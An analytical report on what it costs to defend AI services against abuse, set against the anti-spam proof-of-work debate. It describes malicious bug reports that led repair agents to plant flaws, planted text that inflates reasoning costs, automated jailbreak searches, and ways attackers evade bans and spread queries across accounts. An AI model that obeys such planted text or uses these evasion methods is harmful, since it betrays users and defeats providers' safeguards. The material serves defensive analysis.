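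Researchers have measured forced escalation mainly in cascades (systems that choose which model answers a question) rather than in safety checkers. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) used full access to the models to raise cascades' token cost by up to 148.9% and their running time by up to 108.9%. They also attacked cascades of commercial models that they couldn't inspect, but those attacks aimed to produce wrong answers by stopping queries early, and costs fell by 15% to 45%. Those results therefore provide no evidence that an outsider could run up the bill.

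*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested routers, which choose between a weak and a strong model before either answers. Attacks on one router sent nearly all queries to the strong model. The routers already sent half of ordinary queries there, so even a perfect attack could only double the strong model's share.

### Three thousand to one in program repair

The largest measured gap between the two bills comes from automated program repair, in which an AI agent reads a bug report and writes a fix. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, used a small open model to write 51 malicious reports about five widely used Python projects. Some were meant only to waste resources, and others to plant security flaws. The average costs per report were:

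| Step | Who pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | Attacker | $0.0003 |
| Screening it with a general-purpose model | Defender | $0.001 to $0.003 |
| Processing it with the repair agent | Defender | $0.87 |

The defender pays about 3,000 times as much to process a report as the attacker pays to write it. At these prices, reports that cost 30 cents to write would cost a project about $870 to process. The agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches did what the attacker wanted.

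The best screening model caught 47% of the malicious reports and cost $0.0027 per report screened. Screening therefore saves an average of 41 cents in processing per malicious report, so it pays for itself if more than about one report in 150 is malicious, leaving aside honest reports that it wrongly rejects. Even with screening, an average malicious report would still cost the defender about 46 cents, nearly 1,600 times what it cost to write.

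### Who pays for the extra compute

When a service charges by the token, attackers who send prompts directly pay for the reasoning they cause. At $10 per million tokens, an average puzzle from Liu and colleagues' attack would cost its sender 19 cents. The developer still pays for any checks it doesn't bill for, and other customers may wait longer, but the attack brings in revenue.

Under a flat subscription, the developer pays. An attacker on a $20 monthly plan would use $20 of compute, at the same list price, after about 107 such prompts. The developer's actual cost per token is presumably lower than its list price, so causing a loss would take more prompts.

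When agents read third-party text, an attacker only has to plant the text once, and somebody else pays every time an agent reads it. If 100,000 agents running GPT-5 each read a page that adds three cents to a query, the added cost is $3,000. The user pays it if they are billed by the token. If the company that built the application charges a flat fee and buys tokens from a model provider, the company pays. The provider may earn more from the extra tokens, which would give it less reason to fix the problem.

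Few criminals can make money directly from someone else's computing bill, so the attackers are probably mostly vandals, extortionists and competitors. A jailbreaker also has a motive if the guard lets requests through when its check times out.

### What the remedies cost

A cap on the number of tokens in a response limits the most that any one query can cost. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which 10% of requests came from their attack and the rest were short factual questions:

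| Cap on response length | Attack's share of compute time | Fall in ordinary requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

With the highest cap, attack traffic took 20.7% of compute time even when it made up only 1% of requests, so each malicious request used about 26 times as much time as an ordinary one. The multiple would be smaller on a service whose customers ask harder questions, but a low cap would also hurt those customers more. One model in the study used an average of 12,662 tokens on competition mathematics problems, so a 4,000-token cap would cut off many legitimate answers.

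The developer could instead set the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text. Kumar, Roh and colleagues suggest this because an attacker who controls a document could otherwise influence the budget. But a simple question about a difficult document would then get too little reasoning.

A developer who sets a time limit on a guard must decide what happens when the guard doesn't finish. Zhou and colleagues tested a 30-second limit on a shopping agent with ten tasks. When the agent could proceed after a timeout, it completed six tasks, compared with five when there was no attack, but it submitted payment details without any review. When a timeout blocked the action, the guard blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks. The sample is small, but any time limit forces the same choice. A developer could fall back on a classifier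 that returns only a score, but it would make more mistakes than a guard that reasons.

Screening queries with a cheap filter first works best when attacks look different from ordinary traffic. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' detector caught over 99% of known attacks on routers and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries. On the example service, 2.5% would be 2.5 million queries a day, so the developer should send flagged queries to the cheaper model rather than refuse them. But two filters together caught only 1.6% of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, and none of the three commercial or open guards that Kumar, Roh and colleagues tried flagged their planted text. Having another model rewrite the outside text reduced the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%, and the developer had to pay for the rewriting.

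Per-account budgets limit how much compute a direct attacker can waste, and they don't reduce the reasoning available for any single question. If each account can use $2 of compute a day, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to waste $2,000 a day, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. Heavy but honest users will sometimes reach the limit too. A budget can also harm innocent users when an attacker plants text for their agents to read, because the attack uses up the user's budget and locks them out.

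## Charging the sender: what the anti-spam debate showed

A budget caps how much each account can use. A developer could instead charge for every query, so that an attacker who needs thousands of attempts pays for all of them. Computer scientists debated a similar charge for email for more than a decade, as a way to make spam unprofitable.

### Proof of work

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, began with a complaint: one of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want to charge money, because a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a postage stamp. Instead, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle before the recipient's mail program accepted the message. The puzzle had to meet three conditions:

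- Solving it takes a moderate amount of computation.
- Solving many puzzles together takes about as much work per puzzle as solving one.
- Checking the answer takes very little computation.

In one proposed scheme, the sender might take 10 seconds to solve a puzzle, and the recipient a hundredth of a second to check the answer. Each puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. People could exempt their regular correspondents, and approved bulk mailers could pay a fee to skip the work.

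The best-known version is hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 without knowing of the earlier paper. The scheme, described in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002), uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. The sender combines the recipient's address with one number after another until the hash begins with b zeros. This takes 2^b tries on average, but the recipient needs only one hash to check the result. With b at 20, the sender does about a million times as much work as the recipient. Each extra zero doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's.

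Hashcash makes the sender do extra computation, whereas query-time defences make the developer do it. Hashcash did not end spam, so the ratio between the attacker's compute and the defender's does not decide whether a defence works. That ratio leaves out honest senders, who have to solve the puzzles too.

### How much work to demand

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They worked out from industry estimates that an average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. A useful puzzle had to allow that many and still stop spammers from sending in bulk.

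They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and a spammer running 100 machines might want to earn another $1 a day from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, each machine had to send 40,000 emails a day to bring in that $2. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per email would keep it just below that number.

But spammers could raise their prices. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and at that price a machine needs to send only 2,000 a day. With about three sales per 100,000 emails, advertisers would need a profit of $33 per sale. They could afford that, since mortgage leads were worth $50. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold a machine to 2,000 emails a day, which is 33 times what the average honest machine sends. Spammers would also buy fast machines, while other people use what they already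 own. Even the best puzzles then available ran four times as fast on some computers as on others, so a slow machine could send only about 8 times the average.

Many spammers hijack other people's machines instead of buying their own. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines, about as many as a single virus had recently infected. To keep spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate email, each hijacked machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, about four times the 60 that an average honest machine sends. Enforcing that limit would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message, so the average honest machine would have to compute for nearly six hours a day. To keep spam down to 0.1%, the limit would have to be 25 messages a day, less than half the honest average.

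A margin of 4 or 8 might be enough if everyone sent about the same amount. Laurie and Clayton checked this with a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, excluding a known spammer and machines infected by viruses. Of these customers, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails that day, but a few sent far more. Some people also turned on their computers just before sending a batch, so they had less time to solve puzzles than a spammer whose machines ran all day.

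| Spammers' machines | Work per email | Margin over average use | Honest senders stopped by a daily limit | Honest senders stopped by an hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 43 seconds | 8 | 0.62% | 5% |
| Hijacked | 346 seconds | 4 | 1.56% | 13% |

(The paper doesn't spell out which hourly figure belongs to which puzzle, but Laurie and Clayton's slides for a talk match the 13% to the stricter limit.)

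One honest sender in eight is too many to stop in a system that everyone has to use. Laurie and Clayton wanted a margin of many orders of magnitude. Their estimates of spammers' prices and hijacked machines were rough, but no plausible correction would produce a margin that large.

### Charging by reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted those figures but dropped the assumption that every sender does the same amount of work. In their scheme, unknown senders have to do 350 seconds of work per email. After 14 emails without a spam report, the requirement falls to 10 seconds. If a filter flags an email as spam, the sender has to do 350 seconds of work for each of the next 14.

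They simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. Spammers paid an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders 52. Their results match a simple formula for an honest sender's average price:

L + (H − L)·m / (m + (1 − p)/p)

L and H are the low and high prices, m is the number of emails for which the penalty lasts, and p is the rate of false flags.

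So a filter that is wrong about 1% of honest emails makes senders do the longer computation on 12% of them. The resulting average of 52 seconds is more than the uniform 43 seconds in Laurie and Clayton's first calculation, and slightly above the 50 seconds that Liu and Camp treat as the limit of what honest people can bear. Shortening the penalty to ten emails, as they recommend, brings the average down to about 41 seconds. If false flags doubled to 2%, it would rise to 68.

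The scheme depends much less on how much spam the filter catches. In a version where the higher requirement was 410 seconds of computation per email, a filter that caught only 30% of spam still made spammers spend an average of 334 seconds, because each flag raises the requirement for the next ten emails.

Liu and Camp showed that reputation can widen the gap between spammers and honest senders. Spammers must compute for an average of 349 seconds, just above the 346 that Laurie and Clayton required against hijacked machines, while honest senders compute for about a seventh as long. But the filter accounts for most of the reduction in spam. In 2004 there were about 1.9 spam emails for every legitimate one. A filter that deleted 99% of the spam would leave about two spam emails for every hundred legitimate ones, close to Laurie and Clayton's 1% target without any puzzles. Adding the puzzles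 would cut spam further, but only if nearly everyone adopted them.

Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), cautiously concluded that proof of work "could work" against spam, and suggested low adoption as one reason it hadn't. According to a cryptocurrency course from Nakamoto, the large email services eventually dealt with most spam through machine learning and sender reputation, which was possible because they handled so much mail. Camp and Liu (2007), in *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work*, argue that proof of work survived in the tests websites use to check that visitors are human, because passing them takes effort. That kind of work is harder for a spammer to get from a hijacked computer.

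### Proof of work against AI scrapers

Proof of work returned in early 2025 with Anubis, a program that website owners use against scrapers that collect text for AI companies. A visitor's browser has to find a hash that begins with a set number of zeros. The zeros are hexadecimal digits, so each extra one multiplies the work by 16. The usual setting is four zeros, which takes about 65,000 tries.

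Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated how much computing this requires of a scraper. One solution gives access to a site for a week. If each of the roughly 11,500 people who had marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub ran a protected website, a small, free Google cloud machine could earn a week's access to all those sites in about six minutes. Dwork and Naor had insisted that solving many puzzles together should take no less work than solving each separately. Anubis's puzzles meet that condition, but the week-long pass lets a scraper use one solution for as many pages as it can fetch in that time.

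Honest visitors are also at a much greater disadvantage than Laurie and Clayton assumed. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, roughly estimates that a solution takes 130 milliseconds in a browser and 1.3 milliseconds in a purpose-built program. By those estimates the program is 100 times faster, whereas Laurie and Clayton allowed for a factor of 4. At that ratio, their margin of 33 would fall to one-third, and a puzzle that limited spammers to 2,000 emails a day would limit ordinary users to 20. Zakaria also estimates that ten million solutions a day would waste about 230 person-years of visitors' time each year.

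Still, *More attacks by dump AI-bots* (Brucker, 2025) reported in November that Anubis was lowering the load on attacked servers "a lot", though Brucker expected scrapers to adapt. Anubis's creator, Xe Iaso, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common scrapers can't run the JavaScript the puzzle needs, and that Anubis lets through any scraper that solves it. Much of the early success therefore came from testing what software visitors were running rather than from the amount of computation the puzzle required.

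Scrapers could pass that test once their operators upgraded them, and some soon did. Andy (2025) relayed news of this to a Debian mailing list that August, in *Anubis for Debian Server?*.

The best evidence comes from kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site and posts as K. Ryabitsev-Prime, found that scrapers were solving puzzles at difficulty 5. At difficulty 6, he wrote, only "extremely patient people" could use the site. At Zakaria's speeds, difficulty 6 takes a browser about 34 seconds and a scraper's own program about a third of a second. In another post, Ryabitsev said that Anubis and some analysis of the requests together removed about 45% of them, but he didn't say how much of that was due to the puzzle.

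According to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, the site was receiving six million requests a day by August 2026, perhaps 2% of them from people. Between 14 and 16 of its 90 processor cores were used only to prepare pages for scrapers. Ryabitsev writes in *Creepy crawlies* (2026) that this takes more computation than all legitimate use of the site.

Basing the required computation on reputation would also be difficult here. Ryabitsev says a typical scraper address makes three or four requests and never returns, so he can identify it only after it has gone. Scraper operators route their traffic through millions of home and mobile connections, and Back warned in 2002 that a single client could easily pose as many. Liu and Camp's proposal to require more computation from newcomers would apply to these addresses, but on a public website it would also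 apply to every first-time visitor.

If each of those addresses had to solve one puzzle at difficulty 6, the scrapers would need about 1.7 million solutions a day (at 3.5 requests per address), which would keep six or seven processor cores busy. That is less than half of what kernel.org uses to serve them, and every human visitor would wait half a minute. The cost of seven cores is unlikely to deter an operator who already pays for millions of connections.

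Iaso, in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, announced in September 2026 that the next version will offer puzzles that need a lot of memory as well as processing. Dwork and others proposed the same remedy for email in 2003, because memory speeds vary less between computers than processor speeds do. It should shrink the hundredfold gap, perhaps a great deal. But a scraper that makes four requests from one address would still do no more work for them than a person who reads four pages. According to Borisov, in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, Kernel.org is considering reducing the number of pages a scraper can request and restricting anonymous visitors' access to the pages that put the most load on its servers.

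### What a surcharge would add

Model providers don't need puzzles, because they can already take payment. Most charge software developers by the token, so an attacker on such a plan pays for each attempt. A provider could add a surcharge to deter attacks. Unlike extra checkers or reasoning, a surcharge uses no compute and brings in revenue, so the provider loses only the business it drives away.

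A surcharge raises k in the earlier formula, K = R + n·k. If query fees are the attacker's only cost, K rises in proportion to the price, and so does every honest customer's bill. If the attacker has other costs, K rises more slowly than the price. The earlier estimate put the cost of finding a serious weakness in Anthropic's latest classifiers at about $174,000 for labour and $1,980 for 198,000 queries. Doubling the query price would raise that total by about 1%. To double the total, the provider would have to add 89 cents to the one-cent price of each query.

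Automated searches are more sensitive to price because they need little labour. If the price of every token rose tenfold, the $102 search for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 would cost $1,020. That might deter a curious amateur, but it would drive away far more honest customers than jailbreakers.

In a forum discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek uses password checks to explain when requiring computation makes sense. Websites deliberately use slow functions to check passwords. An honest user needs one check to log in, while someone guessing passwords needs millions, so a delay the user doesn't notice can make guessing impractical.

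An individual who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would take 27 years to send 198,000 queries, but a company whose 1,000 employees each send 200 a day would pass that total in one day. These users are invented, but a service with business customers will have some like them, as the British internet provider did. A uniform charge high enough to stop a jailbreak search would fall hardest on the provider's largest customers.

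Once the attacker has a universal jailbreak, they no longer resemble a spammer. The project in the earlier example needed answers to 50 questions, fewer than the 60 emails an average machine sent each day in 2004. At that volume, an attacker is indistinguishable from an ordinary customer, so a charge that stops the attacker would stop ordinary customers too.

### Mass fraud and weapons

Spam is sensitive to price because each message is worth so little. Liu argues that this is what could make a charge effective, much as Herley does for scalable attacks in general. The most a sender can afford to pay for a message is the response rate multiplied by the profit per sale. Laurie and Clayton's response rates, with a profit of $50, give these limits:

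| Type of message | Response rate | Most the sender can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spam | 0.003% | 0.15 cents |
| Unusually successful spam | 0.013% | 0.65 cents |
| Promotions people signed up for | 0.7% | 35 cents |

Suppose a fraudster uses a jailbroken model to write a separate message to each target, at a cent per query. At either spam response rate, the fraudster loses money even at the ordinary price, so no surcharge is needed. If personal messages worked as well as promotions people had asked for, the provider would have to add more than 34 cents to each query to make them unprofitable. A surcharge of a cent or two would therefore deter only fraud with thin margins, where a message is worth slightly more than the present price.

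The effect of a per-query surcharge also depends on whether each victim needs a separate query. A fraudster can ask for one good message and send it to a million people, so even a $10 surcharge adds only a thousandth of a cent per victim. A long conversation with each victim needs many queries, so the surcharge would affect that kind of fraud most. But the fraudster can still switch to an open-weight model, so the surcharge can't push the cost above that of running one.

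The anti-spam argument hardly works against someone who wants help with a weapon. Dwork and Naor weren't worried about people who found a way round their puzzles, because a cheat who "sends few messages" does little harm. But someone with a universal jailbreak may need only a few messages to do harm. To make 50 answers cost $100,000, the provider would have to charge $2,000 for each. A per-query charge can make it more expensive to find a jailbreak, but it adds little to the cost of using one, and someone who gets the jailbreak from somebody else doesn't pay for the search.

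### When somebody else pays

Hijacked computers undermined proof of work because spammers could make other people's machines do the computing. Attackers on a paid model service can similarly use stolen accounts or API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The account's owner then pays the surcharge, and K hardly changes.

A stolen key is only partly comparable to a hijacked computer. Laurie and Clayton pointed out that a hijacked computer could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing, while the owner of a stolen key will eventually see the bill. A higher price makes the theft show up sooner, though the bill for a project of 50 questions would probably be too small for the owner to notice. Higher prices also make stolen keys more valuable, and a thief can use a key until it reaches a spending limit or somebody cancels it, whereas a hijacked computer's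 speed limits how much work it can do in a day.

### Raising the price after a flag

A provider could try Liu and Camp's approach, with checker models in place of the spam filter. Suppose a query normally costs a cent, but costs 35 cents for new accounts and for the 14 queries after a flag, which is the same ratio as their 10 and 350 seconds. By the formula above, an established honest customer's average price depends heavily on what counts as a flag:

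| What counts as a flag | Honest queries flagged | Average price per query |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal by Anthropic's latest system | 0.05% | 1.2 cents |
| An escalation by that system's first stage | 5.5% | 16 cents |
| A security question flagged by Google's probe | 6.7% | 18 cents |

The 0.05% is again an upper limit, and the table assumes that flags are random. In practice they will cluster on chemists and security researchers, who could pay the high price on half or more of their queries.

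If the provider counted only refusals, the scheme would cost most customers very little and could make searching for jailbreaks much more expensive. An attacker whose attempts were nearly all refused would pay about $69,000 for 198,000 queries instead of $1,980. Opening new accounts wouldn't help, because newcomers also pay the high price.

But a jailbreak that works doesn't trigger a flag. Someone who asked 50 questions from a new account would pay the high price for the first 14 and the normal price for the rest, or $5.26 in all. And a provider that trusts its flags enough to charge a customer 35 times the normal price could close the account on the same evidence.

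## Counting flags across accounts and banning

Most query-time defences check each query separately, so an attacker's thousandth blocked attempt is treated the same as the first. A developer can also count the flagged queries on each account and close the account when there are too many. This takes almost no compute, because the checker has already run and the service only has to add one to a stored number. An attacker running an automated search can lose many accounts this way, because the search needs many attempts and the checker flags many of them.

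### A search with 660,000 queries

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated search had beaten two deployed classifier systems. The search's only feedback was whether the service blocked each query. Beating one system took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, and beating the other took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

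Queries were a small part of the attack's cost. The team spent months developing the search. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. If development took three months at the $50,000 assumed earlier, it cost about 150 times as much as the 660,000 queries. The team also used accounts that were exempt from bans.

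The two systems were Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as of 27 November 2025, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, as of 6 and 7 November. The $330 is therefore not the price of breaking the probe cascade that Anthropic described in January 2026. Both companies have since added defences against this search.

Davies and colleagues think that defences that look at one interaction at a time can slow such a search but probably can't prevent it. They recommend "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. They also note that the repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned.

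### What bans add to the attacker's bill

Suppose a search needs N queries, the checker flags a share f of them, and the service bans an account after T flags. The attacker then needs

accounts = N·f / T

If the checker flags half of 660,000 queries and the service bans an account after 100 flags, the attacker uses up 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, they cost $16,500, which is fifty times the query bill. All three assumptions are invented, so the table changes them one at a time:

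| Assumption changed | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Multiple of query bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,300 | $16,500 | 50 |
| 90% of queries flagged | 5,940 | $29,700 | 90 |
| 10% of queries flagged | 660 | $3,300 | 10 |
| Ban after 10 flags | 33,000 | $165,000 | 500 |
| Ban after 1,000 flags | 330 | $1,650 | 5 |
| Accounts cost $50 | 3,300 | $165,000 | 500 |
| Accounts cost 50 cents | 3,300 | $1,650 | 5 |
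| Search needs 66,000 queries | 330 | $1,650 | 50 |

In the first row, bans multiply the attacker's total cost, including queries, by 51, while the developer's compute hardly changes. With a defence that had an elasticity of 1, the developer would have to spend 51 times as much to get the same result.

Bans raise costs almost entirely for attackers. In the first row, they add 2.5 cents to the attacker's cost per query, which is otherwise 0.05 cents. An honest customer who sends 20 queries a day and has 0.05% of them refused would take about 27 years to collect 100 flags.

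For the team that develops the search, $16,500 is modest compared with the cost of months of skilled work. It matters more to attackers who get the finished tools from someone else, because each of them must pay it for every search.

Bans, like a surcharge, add little to the cost of using a jailbreak that already works, because such a jailbreak rarely triggers a flag. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm over the turns of a conversation. It flagged only 12% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, because the individual turns looked harmless. It flagged 15% of the rest, though some of those may have been failed attacks that deserved a flag.

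### Staying under the limit

An attacker can spread the search over time. If the count restarts every month and the attacker keeps each account just below 100 flags, a year-long search needs only about 280 accounts, which cost about $1,400. But the developer may well change its classifiers several times in that year and undo some of the attacker's progress.

The service could instead ban accounts when flags exceed, say, 5% of their queries. An attacker would avoid a ban by adding harmless queries until there were 20 queries for every flag. The resulting 6.6 million queries would cost $3,300 at the original search's price per query, a fifth of the cost of replacing banned accounts.

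A fixed count has the opposite problem. A company whose 1,000 employees each send 200 queries a day would collect 100 flags daily if 0.05% of the queries were refused. The developer could count flags for each employee separately, but only if the company provides a way to tell them apart.

The attacker can also run part of the search on an open model, where nobody counts flags. If they moved nine-tenths of the queries there, they would need only a tenth as many accounts, provided the results transferred to the hosted model.

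### Buying, renting and stealing accounts

A stock of 3,300 accounts is well within reach of a large organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by Chinese AI companies that used fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Three of them show how differently operators spread their queries:

| Operator | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
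|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

At Moonshot's ratio, a search with 660,000 queries would need about 11,800 accounts. If the checker flagged half the queries, each account would collect only 28 flags, so none would reach the limit of 100. But the accounts would cost $59,000 at $5 each, so an attacker who cared only about money would do better to use each account until it was banned.

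Smaller attackers can rent access. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Google describes an underground service, Xanthorox, that claimed to have its own model but ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Flags from all of a reseller's customers count against the same accounts, so one customer's search could get everyone cut off. A reseller would probably charge more for that risk or refuse the business.

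Other attackers steal accounts. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Banning a stolen key also cuts off service to the key's owner.

Bans often fail to keep a determined operator out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using new subscriptions under fresh identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to another pool. OpenAI says that malicious users sometimes work with several companies' models, so a ban by one company may only move them to another company's models.

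Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together, which can greatly increase the number an attacker needs. If every ban also removed four unused accounts from the same pool, the attacker in the example would have to buy 16,500 accounts for $82,500.

### Linking accounts by their queries

Developers usually link accounts through payment details, devices and network addresses, all of which attackers can disguise. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether the queries alone could link accounts. The study was about distillation, not jailbreaks. Khilar placed 50 attacking accounts, each about as active as a typical user, among real users of a chat service.

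Khilar's monitor represents the topics of each account's queries as a list of numbers. It looks for a group of accounts whose topics shift together and compares that group with the most tightly coordinated groups of ordinary users in past weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none in earlier tests. Analysing one week's sample of accounts took about 0.2 seconds on a single graphics processor.

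The samples contained at most 364 accounts, and the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of them. On a service with 100,000 accounts, an attacker with 50 accounts would control 0.05%. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no practical detector that caught most campaigns without too many false alarms.

Ordinary users also coordinate. Students work on the same homework, and companies send templated prompts from several accounts. When Khilar simulated a customer testing the model on a standard set of maths questions from 3 or 10 accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. An attacker can make a campaign harder to tell apart from such groups, which increases the time needed to detect it. If each week gives an average amount of evidence d, measured as the relative entropy between weeks with and without a campaign, the best test needs about

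ln(1/α) / d

weeks, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. Halving d doubles the wait. That is a serious problem with jailbreaks, because a search may be over before the monitor has enough evidence, and banning the accounts then doesn't take the jailbreak away from the attacker.

The method worked better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. When it knew 30% of them, the method found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, though Khilar assumed that the provider also knew the campaign's size and could set the ideal threshold. In a jailbreak search, the provider could start from the accounts with the most flags. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that switching between accounts may also leave its own pattern.

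### Wrongful bans

A developer can lower the flag limit without using more compute, but it will ban more innocent people. Google's probe, described earlier, flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions. A researcher who sent 20 such questions a day would reach 100 flags in about 75 days, and 10 in about a week. So the ten-flag limit that would cost the attacker $165,000 would also ban many of the people who find and fix software vulnerabilities.

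Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the January edition. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 succeeded, which is 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The share of wrongful bans probably lies between those figures, because people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some honest customers won't bother.

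Human review before every ban would prevent some mistakes, but it would reduce the developer's cost advantage. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, a review costs $5, as much as the account cost the attacker. At that rate, reviewing all 11.4 million bans would cost $57 million, while reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would cost about $2 million.

The developer can also restrict an account instead of closing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company considers higher risk. On these accounts, Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitors use more context. If OpenAI misjudges a customer, that customer loses some answers but keeps the account.

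### How much data the developer keeps

A developer can count flags without storing any prompts. But it usually needs the text to link accounts by their queries or to check whether a ban was fair. Many business customers want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps neither prompts nor answers. The platform for virologists used a service with zero data retention to hide its content, and its users could still reach Claude through that service after the bans.

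Anthropic has argued that detecting misuse in biology requires retaining at least some data. But Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company backed away from its retention requirement for enterprise customers in September, after they complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive material. Anthropic is developing a system meant to give these customers the privacy of zero retention while keeping its safeguards against misuse.

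### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Companies also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

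If identity checks raised the price of a usable account from $5 to $50, the accounts in the example would cost $165,000 instead of $16,500. The checks would do much less against an attacker using a stolen account that its owner had already verified. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many users will face a check. Privacy advocates object to AI companies collecting identity data from millions of people. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal.

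Developers also use identity to decide who gets riskier kinds of help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. By April, OpenAI was planning to extend its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

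In OpenAI's tests, Astra under its normal safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for code demonstrating an exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The programme lets OpenAI keep strict rules for everyone else without turning away all legitimate security work. Anthropic likewise expects to block Fable 5 from helping with exploit development and simulated attacks until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

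Trusted access makes each approved account more valuable to steal. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted identities, and the company still monitors approved users and blocks their most dangerous requests. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities.

### Patching after the first sighting

Developers can also shorten how long a jailbreak works. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt their safeguards after seeing a few examples, instead of building a defence that resists every attack in advance. OpenAI now has a programme that investigates newly reported jailbreaks around the clock.

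If a project needs access for W days and each jailbreak lasts L days, the attacker needs about W/L searches. Suppose the project takes 90 days and each search costs $16,830, including queries and accounts:

| Useful life of a jailbreak | Searches needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | $16,830 |
| 18 days | 5 | $84,150 |
| 1 day | 90 | $1.5 million |

So bans and patches make each other more effective. Without bans, 90 searches would cost only $29,700. The figures in the table hold only if every patch forces the attacker to start again. A narrow patch might leave most of the jailbreak intact, and the next search would cost less.

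Anthropic took roughly eighteen days in June 2026 to train a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report, while Fable 5 was offline. Finding a jailbreak can take far less time. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS lists several possible responses to a serious jailbreak, including patching it, restricting the model to verified users, and shutting off public access. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix.

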